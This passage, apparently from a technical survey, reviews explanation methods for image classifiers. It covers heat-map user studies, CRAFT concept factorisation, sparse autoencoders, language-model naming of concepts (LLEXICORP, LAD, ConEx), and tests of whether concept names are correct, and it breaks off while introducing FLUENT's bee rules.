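Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, with a utility of 1.34 (82.5/61.6). Occlusion and SmoothGrad also did significantly better than no explanation. For the leaves, the significant improvements came from the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The gradient map was one of the two least useful methods in the husky task, so a method's performance in one task is a poor guide to its performance in another. No method helped with the foxes.

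### Why the heat maps failed for foxes

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the failure. One was that the fox heat maps were unfaithful, but scores on the deletion test didn't explain it. If anything, the more faithful methods were slightly less useful across the tasks. Another was that the maps were too complicated to read. They estimated complexity by how well a map compresses as a JPEG. Simpler maps tended to be more useful in the husky task, but the fox maps were no more complicated than the others.

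The third reason was that the highlighted parts of the two classes looked too much alike. The researchers tested this by using LPIPS, a program that approximates people's judgements of visual similarity, to compare the regions highlighted for one class with those for the other. Utility fell as similarity rose, and similarity was high for every method in the fox task.

They think the heat maps showed people where the important features were, but not what they were. If a heat map highlights snow in one picture and grass in another, the location is almost enough to reveal the rule. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responded to a pointed tip, a narrow base or something else.

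This is plausible, but the correlation comes from only three tasks, which differed in other ways too. In particular, the researchers chose the two foxes because the network often confused them, and its mistakes may not have followed any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. A better test would be to give people the missing "what" and see whether they could then predict the fox classifier's answers.

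### Factorising the activations

Several of the same researchers built a method that could provide it. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) begins with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a network labelled "shovel". An ordinary heat map didn't explain the mistake. The new method found two influential concepts, which the researchers interpreted as dirt and ski trousers. Both are common in photographs of people shovelling, since people wear ski trousers to clear snow from their driveways.

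CRAFT first takes random crops from pictures that the classifier assigns to a class, whether correctly or not. An earlier method, ACE, cut pictures into segments and filled in the surroundings with a constant value, which can affect the activations. CRAFT instead enlarges each crop to the size of a full picture, since many modern networks were trained on crops.

The program runs the crops through the network and averages each channel's activations over all positions. It stores the results in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop and one column per channel, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to $A$:

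$$A \approx UW^{\mathsf{T}}, \qquad U \ge 0,\quad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. None of the numbers can be negative, so a crop's activations are a sum of concepts, with none subtracted. This method is called non-negative matrix factorisation.

A person interprets a concept by looking at the crops where it is most strongly present. For "chain saw", the researchers recognised the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Nobody had to collect examples of jeans beforehand, so the method can find concepts that a user of TCAV would not have thought to test.

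The factorisation often has more than one solution, so the same activations can be split into different concepts. In the earlier example of the grey box and its two channels, a crop from the middle of the box might have the activations (3, 0), for grey and outline, and a crop from a corner might have (1, 2). One solution has the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), or "grey" and "outline", and the corner contains one unit of grey and two of outline. Another has (1, 0) and (1, 2), or "grey" and "grey corner", and the corner is one unit of "grey corner". Both solutions reproduce the activations exactly, so the equation gives no reason to prefer either.

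### Splitting, ranking and locating concepts

A concept from a late layer can be a mixture, because a network's representations of different pictures of the same class become more similar in later layers. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer. This can produce several narrower concepts, and users can repeat the process.

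A concept that makes sense to people may not matter to the classifier, so CRAFT also estimates importance. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs them through the rest of the network. If the output $Y$ varies a lot when only concept $i$ changes, the concept is important. The measure is called the total Sobol index:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all multipliers except } M_i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

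For example, if the score is $3M_1 + M_2$, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If the score is $M_1 M_2$, so that the class needs both concepts, each index is 4/7. These indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two concepts.

TCAV's derivatives tend to be noisy in layers far from the output. Using more than 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance and found that the classifier's score dropped faster with the Sobol ranking than with TCAV's.

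The ranking still depends on which factorisation the program found. For the corner crop and the model that relies on grey alone, the first solution gives "grey" an index of 1 and "outline" an index of 0. The second gives all the importance to "grey corner". A user who described that concept as "corners" would misunderstand the model, even though the calculation is correct.

Finally, CRAFT makes a separate heat map for each concept. For a new picture, it keeps the concept vectors fixed and finds the amounts of each concept that together best reproduce the picture's activations. It also calculates how those amounts would change if the activations changed slightly, so an attribution method such as Grad-CAM can work backward from the amount of one concept instead of the class score.

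### The same tasks with concepts

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT and ACE on the three tasks that Colin and colleagues used. They also tested a version of CRAFT that showed people the important concepts for each class, but no concept heat maps for individual pictures. The table compares the results with those of the most useful of the six heat map methods in each task.

| Shown with the study pictures | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
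|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best heat map method | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

In the husky task, people who saw only concepts did about as well as people who saw only Grad-CAM maps, and people who saw both predicted the classifier almost perfectly. This is the strongest evidence that "where" and "what" complement each other. The leaf results are less impressive because CRAFT beat the best heat maps by only about one percentage point, a difference that chance could easily produce with groups of around 30 people. Fel and colleagues also took the heat map figures from the earlier study, so they were comparing new participants with that study's participants.

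The fox results are the main problem for the idea that people lacked only the "what". CRAFT should have helped most there, but people who saw its concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation, and only slightly better than chance.

The fox result doesn't necessarily refute the idea. CRAFT may have missed the features that separate the foxes, or it may have found them but displayed them in crops that looked alike to people. The classifier's mistakes may also be impossible to learn from so few pictures, whatever explanation people are given. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis, considers a further possibility, that the network classifies images too differently from the way people do. Fel trained networks to imitate human explanations and found that their accuracy also improved. That makes the possibility worth taking seriously, but it doesn't explain the fox result.

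### When knowing where is enough

Heat maps have also helped only modestly in other studies of prediction. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's answers. The half who also saw LRP heat maps for the examples predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

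Neither figure is good, because anybody who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four. Across all groups, participants predicted 79% of the correct detections but only 47% of the false alarms and 37% of the misses. They expected the network to be correct in about two thirds of the photographs, but it was correct in only six of the 14.

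The heat maps had a larger effect on what people thought the network was using. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants to list features that the network was sensitive to, and sorted the answers into things a heat map could highlight, such as ears and legs, and general properties, such as colour, background and lighting. Things a heat map could highlight made up 84% of the answers from participants who saw heat maps and 55% from those who didn't. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that the maps may lead people to overlook properties that aren't tied to a location in the image. They didn't measure which features the network used, so it isn't known whether the heat maps made people better informed or only focused them on features that a map can highlight.

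The psychologist Romy Müller (not the LRP researcher Müller) reviewed 68 such user studies from 52 publications in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024). Of the 47 studies that compared heat maps with no explanation, 55% reported a benefit, 30% reported harm and 70% reported no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report different effects in different conditions, and Müller warns against reading much into them.

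Whether heat maps helped people depended more on the task than on the method. They helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias in the classifier. They generally didn't help people classify pictures themselves, either of everyday objects or medical scans. One exception was in teaching, where people classified new pictures more accurately after training with heat maps that highlighted the distinguishing features of similar categories.

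Müller argues that heat maps are useful when the location of the highlighted area is enough to work out what the classifier used. This fits the snow behind the wolves and the ears of the foxes. If the heat maps highlighted both the letters and the picture, it also fits the captioned photographs, where people reading heat maps were right 52% of the time. When location isn't enough, Müller recommends combining heat maps with concepts.

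There is less evidence for this rule than one would expect from the number of studies. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests. Müller cites three publications for the claim that heat maps don't explain confusions between similar classes, but two of them, by Colin and colleagues and by Fel and colleagues, share the same heat map results. Müller also concludes that adding concepts was better than heat maps alone in every study that tried it. CRAFT did do better overall, but on the fox task it scored below all six heat map methods.

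### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT finds a fairly small set of concepts for one class at a time. Much of the newer work uses sparse autoencoders, which learn thousands of features shared by all classes. *Sparks of Explainability* treats concept extraction as dictionary learning, in which a program describes each set of activations as a combination of entries from a learned list. Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders are two ways to learn the list.

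The list is so long because single channels often respond to several unrelated things. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that networks represent more features than they have channels by representing each feature as a direction across many channels.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, describe the basic design. If $x$ is a set of activations, an encoder computes feature strengths $z$ and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activations:

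$$z = \sigma(W^{\mathsf{T}}x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b'$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction for one feature. In a common version, $\sigma$ keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $b'$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. In one of Benou and Riklin Raviv's experiments, the network represented each patch of a picture with 768 numbers, and the autoencoder rebuilt those numbers from 12 active features out of 8,192.

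Sparsity helps to select between solutions, but the result isn't always the one a person would choose. In the grey box example, suppose that only one feature may be active for each crop. Reproducing the corner would take both "grey" and "outline", so the autoencoder has to learn "grey corner" as a single feature. Real autoencoders allow more active features, but they still benefit from combining things that often occur together into one feature.

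According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), researchers have used sparse autoencoders to recover object parts, textures and other attributes from vision networks. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* cites earlier researchers who say that one should also change the feature and check that the model responds as the interpretation predicts.

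In an experiment of this kind, Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a classifier on the autoencoder's features and, for each labelled part of an animal or object, found the feature that best matched the part's outline. Suppressing the "snake body" feature inside the outline lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7% on average, while suppressing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. This shows that the feature affects the classifier's prediction and that the effect comes from the part of the image showing the snake's body. However, a feature for scales or for a curved shape could pass the same test, so the result doesn't establish that the feature represents a snake's body.

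In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that CRAFT's concepts aren't part of the calculation that produces the classifier's answer, so their importance and location have to be estimated afterwards. They insert a sparse autoencoder into a type of network whose outputs can be broken down exactly. The rest of the network receives only the activations the autoencoder rebuilds, and each class score is the sum of the concepts' contributions. The change lowers accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

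FaCT is therefore not purely post-hoc, but it can break a mistake down by concept. When the network labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", FaCT found four concepts that supported both answers, including balls and jerseys, one that supported only volleyball, and one that supported only basketball. An ordinary heat map for the same picture didn't make the source of the confusion clear.

### Do people recognise the discovered concepts?

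A discovered concept is only useful to someone who can see what its example pictures have in common. Fel and colleagues tested whether people could do this by showing 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people five crops, four from one concept and one from a different concept of the same class, and asking them to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The experts were right 70% of the time and the others 61%. With narrower concepts from CRAFT's repeated splitting, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, though the experts' improvement wasn't statistically significant.

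Participants also saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the narrow concept or with the broader one that the narrow concept came from. They chose the narrow concept about three quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a crop will usually look more like the other pictures in a small group of similar ones than like those in a larger group, whether or not the small group matches anything the network uses.

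Later researchers have varied these tests. In a study described in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people looked for intruders, picked further pictures that belonged to a concept, and named concepts in one or two words. In a study for *ConEx*, 58 people saw a picture with one highlighted concept and chose the matching explanation from five candidates of the same class. In another version, people see the pictures that activate a feature most and least, then choose which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that earlier researchers ran this test on 720 features from nine models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret.

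Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate on a five-point scale how interpretable concepts were. The volunteers found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than single channels of the same type of network. Adding heat maps to the example pictures raised the ratings for concepts from early layers by about half a point on average, and by 2.5 points for one concept, an upward-facing curve. The pictures contained too many objects for people to notice the shared curve without heat maps showing where it was.

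These tests mostly measure whether people can find a pattern in the pictures, which is easier than predicting what the model will do. Someone who sees four grey corners and a piece of tree bark will pick out the bark as the intruder without knowing whether the feature depends on colour, shape or both. A stricter test would repeat Colin and colleagues' prediction task with features from a sparse autoencoder.

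None of these methods names what it finds. CRAFT returns a column of numbers and a set of crops, and the researchers wrote "ski pants" beside one of them. Programs can suggest names, but they are unreliable even under ideal conditions. When Benou and Riklin Raviv gave their naming program perfect outlines of 40 parts and a list of 51 possible names, it named 18 of the parts correctly and gave another eight the name of the whole object.

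## Naming the parts of an electric guitar that a classifier relies on

Concept Relevance Propagation, the method that produced "red spot" and "dots" for the woodpecker, gives a person a heat map and example pictures from which to name each channel. To compute a channel's heat map, Achtibat and colleagues add a switch to layer-wise relevance propagation at the layer of interest:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, \delta_{jc}\, R_j$$

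Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the part it passes back to input $i$. The value $z_{ij}$ is input $i$'s contribution to the neuron, and $z_j$ is the total contribution from all inputs. The switch $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if the neuron belongs to the chosen channel $c$ and 0 otherwise, so only that channel's relevance reaches the pixels.

The pictures in which a channel is most relevant aren't always the ones that activate it most, so its name can depend on which pictures are used to choose it. Achtibat and colleagues judged by activation that a group of channels in one network detected white strokes, but found from relevance that the network used them for written characters. One of them, channel 361, helped the network recognise safes, whistles, mops and can openers by watermarks on the photographs. But the channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and the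 threads of a spider's web, so "watermark" is a good name for it only in some classes.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from an explanation if a thick black border had influenced a network. With one heat map per channel plus example pictures, people were right 89.1% of the time when the border had an influence and 72.6% when it had none. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%, and with Integrated Gradients they were close to guessing. But the question already mentioned the border, so participants didn't have to name it themselves.

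### Names from a language model

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that can also process images, to name the parts. For each of the five most relevant channels, GPT-4o receives the example pictures with their heat maps and describes the pattern they share. It then receives this description, the original photograph, the channel's heat map and the predicted class, and explains how the pattern relates to the prediction. Finally, it summarises the five explanations in plain language.

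In one example, a network was 86% confident that a photograph showed an American chameleon. GPT-4o named five of the channels in one layer: "lizards" (41% of the relevance), "elongated shapes with distinct edges" (21%), "elongated green leaves or stems" (21%), a rough, scaly texture (9%) and "circular holes or openings" (8%). The percentages add up to 100, so they leave out the layer's other channels. The name "circular holes or openings" came from pictures of cassette reels and birdhouses, while the heat map for the chameleon highlighted its eye. This name is more informative than "eye" would have been, because it suggests that the channel responds to many round things.

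The second step is harder to trust. The instructions let GPT-4o connect a name to a highlighted region if the two are identical, look alike, or often occur together. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, a channel named "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns" highlighted the French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries have a similar shape and are commonly served with cheeseburgers. The network may well have learned these connections. But GPT-4o already had the answer, "cheeseburger", and with so many permitted connections it could probably have justified a wrong name too.

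Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the explanations for eight pictures. They agreed 78% of the time that the name described a pattern the example pictures shared, but only 61% of the time that it fitted the highlighted area. GPT-4o produced all the names. Including some deliberately wrong ones would have shown whether the volunteers could tell a correct explanation from one that was only fluent.

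*Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2023) describes an older system and includes an unintended example of the problem. The system crops the highlighted region and uses CLIP, a vision-language model, to choose a label for it. A template adds the position, size and main colours to form a caption, and ChatGPT writes a report from the caption. In one example, the caption for "tiger cat" described a dog and the caption for "bull mastiff" described a cat. ChatGPT repeated both descriptions but still concluded that each heat map fell on the corresponding animal and that the network could probably classify them accurately.

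CLIP also made mistakes, such as labelling a go-kart and its driver "car" and calling one of two identical birds a kite. A better model than CLIP would make fewer such errors, but its captions would still describe only the picture. The four models that shared a heat map for the grey box would all get the same caption, even though one of them ignores grey.

### Choosing the words first

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, connect the words to the classifier's own activations. CRAFT factorises the activations and leaves a person to name the results. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), starts with the names. For the class "electric guitar", it works as follows:

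1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, proposes 25 phrases of two or three words, such as "maple neck", "tuning pegs", "metal strings" and "stage lighting". Filters remove phrases that are too general, contain the name of the class or nearly repeat another phrase.
2. A program makes 49 copies of each guitar picture, each with a small red circle at a different point on a 7 by 7 grid. CLIP measures how well each copy matches each phrase, which gives a coarse map for every phrase.
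3. The program keeps these maps fixed and finds a pattern of channel activations for each phrase, so that the maps and patterns together reproduce the classifier's activations as closely as possible.

The third step solves

$$\min_{W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \bar{A} - S W^{\mathsf{T}} \rVert^2$$

The matrix $\bar{A}$ has one row for each location in each picture and one column for each channel. Each column of $S$ is CLIP's map for one phrase, and the matching column of $W$ is that phrase's concept vector. LAD learns only $W$. Ordinary factorisation, $A \approx UW^{\mathsf{T}}$, learns both $U$ and $W$, so the same activations can yield "grey" and "outline" or "grey" and "grey corner".

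Suppose that a picture has three locations (the guitar's neck, its tuning pegs and a blank wall) and that the classifier's layer has two channels. CLIP's map for "maple neck" is 1 at the neck, 0.5 at the pegs and 0 at the wall. Its map for "tuning pegs" is 1 at the pegs and 0 elsewhere. The activations are on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

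The solution is that "maple neck" stands for 4 units of the first channel and "tuning pegs" for 3 units of the second.

To explain a new picture, LAD keeps the same concept vectors and finds the amounts of each that best reproduce the activations at every location. It no longer needs CLIP. In the published guitar pictures, "maple neck" highlighted the neck every time, while the leading concept from FACE, a rival method, highlighted different parts of the guitar in different pictures. FACE also factorises activations, but it penalises concepts that fail to preserve the classifier's outputs.

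### What the ImageNet scores measure

Akash and colleagues tested the methods on 500 ImageNet classes. Their insertion score measures how well the classifier's performance recovers as the most important concepts return, and their deletion score measures how far performance falls as these concepts disappear. Higher is better for both, whereas lower was better in the pixel version of the deletion test. ICE is another factorisation method. The last row is LAD with learned coefficients in place of CLIP's maps.

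| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| LAD without the language anchor | 0.942 | 0.507 |

LAD performs best on insertion and FACE on deletion. Akash and colleagues attribute FACE's lead on deletion to its freedom to use any direction that affects the output, including directions nobody could interpret. Accepting a slightly worse result on deletion in return for names seems reasonable, provided the names are correct.

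Akash and colleagues take the drop in deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507 as evidence that language guides the method to directions that matter to the classifier. CLIP's maps clearly change which directions the method finds. But FACE and CRAFT don't use language either, and they score 0.939 and 0.808, so leaving out language doesn't by itself explain a low score. A better control would still use fixed maps but make them from the wrong words, such as phrases for bananas when explaining guitars. If the scores stayed high, the benefit would come from having fixed maps, whatever the phrases said. Akash and colleagues don't report such a test.

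The reconstruction, insertion and deletion scores don't depend on the words themselves. They would stay the same if somebody swapped the labels "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" after CLIP had produced the maps. The names depend on how CLIP matches each phrase to a part of the image.

Phrases with similar maps are also hard to separate. If CLIP gave "fretted scale" exactly the same map as "maple neck" in the example, the equation would determine only the sum of their two vectors. "Maple neck" could get all 4 units of the first channel, or it could get 1 and "fretted scale" the other 3. The filter for near-duplicates wouldn't remove either phrase, because frets and necks are different things, and the filter compares what phrases mean, not where the things they name appear in the image, which for frets and necks is nearly always the same place.

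LAD also shows a percentage beside each name, which is easy to misread. It is the concept's share of the reconstruction:

$$\hat{c}_k = \frac{\lVert \hat{S}_k \rVert\, \lVert W_k \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \hat{S}_j \rVert\, \lVert W_j \rVert}$$

$\hat{S}_k$ is the map of concept $k$ for the new picture. In the example with three locations, "maple neck" gets 60% and "tuning pegs" 40%. Suppose that the score for "electric guitar" depends only on the second channel. "Maple neck" then has no influence on the score but still gets 60%, because the formula doesn't include the weights that turn activations into class scores. The insertion and deletion tests do run the classifier, but the published results are averages over many classes. To find out whether a classifier relies on the neck of a particular guitar, one would have to remove only that concept and see how the score changes.

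Some of the names also look doubtful. On photographs of skin lesions, "fluid filled" and "thin membrane" highlighted a ring around the edge of the lesion, and LAD's deletion score was only 0.418, though still the highest of the methods tested. On a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head. "Cold blooded", a phrase for crocodiles, highlighted rocks and water. Akash and colleagues report these results as limitations. "Cold blooded" also isn't a visible property, although the instructions called for visible ones.

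### Outlining the named parts

*ConEx* also starts with a language model's guesses, but it looks for each named thing in the pictures before building a concept vector. GPT-4o suggests attributes for a class, such as "long sharp beak" for a green heron, and a segmentation model outlines matching regions. ConEx keeps an attribute only if the segmentation model finds it in at least 15% of the class's pictures and the outlines meet a threshold for overlap with the object. These filters remove many useless guesses, but they check the phrases against the pictures without using the classifier.

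For each remaining concept, ConEx takes 100 outlined segments that show it and 100 that show other concepts. It masks the surroundings inside the network, so that only the segment produces activations, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_k = \mu_k^+ - \mu_k^-$$

ConEx makes the concept's heat map by multiplying a map of where this vector is active by relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, so the heat map highlights only regions that both match the concept and matter to the prediction. ConEx then blanks out the region where the concept is active and measures the relative drop in the class's probability. This tests the classifier more directly than LAD's percentages do, but blanking out a yellow beak removes both its colour and its shape, so the test can't separate their effects.

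The researchers propose two scores to check the vectors. Vector-Concept Match is the average cosine similarity between a concept's vector and the activations of new segments that show the concept. Concept-Class Match is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the gradient of the class score, so it measures whether moving in the concept's direction would raise the class score. For a ResNet50, a common convolutional network, ConEx scored 0.68 on the first, compared with 0.56 for the best rival, and 28.0 on the second, compared with 23.0 (apparently cosines multiplied by 100).

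A high Vector-Concept Match doesn't establish that the vector's name is right. The new segments come from the same segmentation model as the ones used to build the vector. If the model outlines the whole head when segmenting a "yellow beak", both sets will show heads, and the vector will match the new segments very well. The score also uses only segments that are supposed to show the concept, so a vector that responded to every part of a bird could score well.

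In the matching study described earlier, participants chose the correct explanation 72.1% of the time for ConEx, 58.5% for ACE and 34.3% for MCD, another method for discovering concepts. They could choose up to three of the five candidates, so the chance of guessing correctly isn't fixed at 20%. The result shows only that ConEx's concepts are easier to recognise.

Researchers can check explanations more directly on FunnyBirds, computer-drawn birds made of five parts, by redrawing a bird without its beak or tail and measuring how much the class score changes. ConEx, which was given the part names in advance, had the highest correctness score, 0.64. On this scale, 0.5 means no correlation between a part's importance in the explanation and the effect of removing it, so 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28, and Grad-CAM's 0.56 corresponds to 0.12. Even with correct names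 and clean pictures, the explanations were only weakly related to what the classifier used.

### Sheep in a photograph of a horse and a dog

LAD uses CLIP to find where a phrase fits best in a picture, whether or not the named thing is there. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Hallucinations* how this can mislead. They computed heat maps for the word "sheep" on a photograph of a horse and a dog, using CLIP and similar models. Several attribution methods highlighted the animals.

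This also happened across 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. CLIP heat maps made with the attribution method LeGrad had an overlap score of 58.7 when the prompt named the object in the picture and 40.9 when it named something absent. With CheferCAM, the scores were 48.7 and 44.9, so the map hardly depended on whether the prompt named an object in the picture.

Bilgiç and colleagues trace the problem to the way these models represent text. Each word or phrase is a vector, and the vectors for different things overlap. Among all pairs of ImageNet class names, the average cosine similarity is 0.59 and no pair has a similarity of zero. If a heat map depends linearly on the text vector, which is only approximately true for some methods, then

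$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta \cdot V_{\text{horse}} + \text{remainder}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two text vectors. With a cosine of 0.6, the map for "sheep" contains the map for "horse" at 60% strength. Many programs then rescale each map so that its highest value is 1, which can make the faint copy as bright as the original. LAD rescales its maps in this way too.

The proposed correction removes from the prompt's vector whatever it shares with a list of related words. This makes right and wrong words easier to tell apart, mostly by improving the maps for the right ones. On average, the overlap for correct prompts rose from 48.2 to 51.6, while the overlap for absent objects barely changed (from 40.1 to 40.3).

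These heat maps explain CLIP, not a separate classifier, and LAD uses CLIP differently, with circles. When LAD explains a new picture, it can also assign an amount of zero to a concept that is absent. But if CLIP produces a plausible map for "stage lighting" in photographs with no stage, the concept vector will include something else that was in those places.

### When the named feature is absent

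Names can be wrong even if people choose the concepts and supply examples. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models. These models compute concept vectors in a trained network and add a new final layer that predicts the class from the concept values. The test used about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, in which people had recorded 112 properties such as wing colour and beak shape.

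For correctly classified birds, the concept the model ranked most important was present in the picture only about 55% of the time. For an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat", and "black throat" was also among the top five. Aysel and colleagues blame natural correlations between concepts. For example, a vector for hooves can pick up other features of grazing animals and score highly in a picture where the hooves are out of sight.

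Some of these explanations may be accurate but mislabelled. A concept's importance is its value in the picture multiplied by its weight for the class. If "white throat" has a negative value for this bird and a negative weight for redstarts, the product is positive, so the absence of a white throat counts as evidence for "redstart". The label would then need to be "no white throat". Networks can use absence as evidence, and *What is Missing?* (2026) is about neurons that respond to it. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the top one was present 85% of the time, which fits this possibility but doesn't rule out correlated concepts.

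The locations were no better. The researchers marked the most active twelfth of the picture for each top concept, and it contained the centre of the right body part 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a twelfth chosen at random. When they marked half of the picture, it contained the centre 59% of the time. The map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body, and the map for "blue crown" highlighted an area around a leg. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) found the same kind of error in models that get their concepts from a language model, whose heat maps for named concepts often fell on irrelevant regions or on several parts at once.

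### Too broad or too narrow

A systematic test of a name needs pictures that fit it and pictures that don't. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets. The neuron responds to the two test pictures of dogs and the one of a cat, but not to those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Proposed name | Share of activating pictures that fit the name | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Intersection over union |
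|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The semantic match test checks both whether the pictures that activate a channel fit its name and whether pictures that fit the name activate the channel. Using only the first check, one couldn't reject the name "animal" for a channel that responds only to dogs, or, using only the second, the name "dog" for a channel that responds to all animals. In LLEXICORP, GPT-4o names channels from the activating pictures alone, so it can't check whether "lizards" should have been "reptiles", or the reverse.

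Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for evaluating names. In one test, they randomly removed half of a concept's correct labels, and in the other, they added extra labels. Either change should lower the score. Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses a measure that failed, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), to check names against images generated from them, but it also reports a correlation on real images.

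A neuron's name can pass a test that uses only pictures fitting the name and still describe the neuron poorly. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) checked names for 64 neurons with new pictures from an image search. It confirmed the 32 names for which at least 80% of the fitting pictures activated the neuron. The neuron named "snowy mountain" responded to 95% of the pictures that fitted its name, but also to 53% of the others. It probably responds to something common in mountain scenes, but its activation by a new picture would be little reason to expect a mountain.

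Other researchers use pictures with existing labels, as in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), or ask a language model whether the named thing is in the picture. *CFM* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini for this, and points out that the method measures whether a concept is present in the picture, not how much it contributes to a classification.

To test the name "maple neck", one could start with pictures of guitars that have dark or painted necks. If the concept is as active on those as on pale necks, "neck" may be right, but "maple" is wrong. Pictures of maple furniture and violin necks would show whether the concept responds to the wood or to long, narrow shapes with strings. A further test would be needed to show that the classifier relies on the concept. One could repaint a maple neck in a photograph and see whether the score for "electric guitar"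 drops. Removing the neck would be less informative because something has to fill the gap, and *What is Missing?* notes that the filling can introduce new concepts.

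## Explaining bee photographs in an entomologist's terms

Methods for naming concepts usually produce a list, such as "maple neck, tuning pegs, metal strings". A list doesn't show how the concepts combine. Suppose one classifier outputs "box" only if a picture contains both grey and a square outline, while another outputs "box" if it contains either. For a grey box, "grey, square" is a correct list for both classifiers, but only the second would label a red box "box". Lists also tend to leave out absent features. "White throat" was a puzzling explanation for a black-throated redstart, but "no white throat" might have been correct.

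In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) want explanations to include "and", "or" and "not". Their example is an entomologist who explains a photograph of a bee to a beginner. The entomologist might say that this is a green metallic sweat bee because it has a green head and thorax (the middle part of the body) and pollen on its hind legs, and it has neither a fuzzy body nor dense hair on its hind legs. The entomologist can point to the green and the pollen in the photograph, but needs a picture of another bee to show what a fuzzy body looks like.

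### From a photograph to a rule

Their method, FLUENT, automates this. It needs a list of concepts and a set of rules from an expert. For the bees, there are four concepts and three rules, which Mirhaji and colleagues wrote for this task and don't offer as general identification criteria:

- Bumble bee: fuzzy body, and no dense hair on the hind legs
- Green metallic sweat bee: green head and thorax, and pollen on the hind legs, and no fuzzy body, and no dense hair on the hind legs
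- Hairy leg bee: fuzzy body, and dense hair on the hind legs

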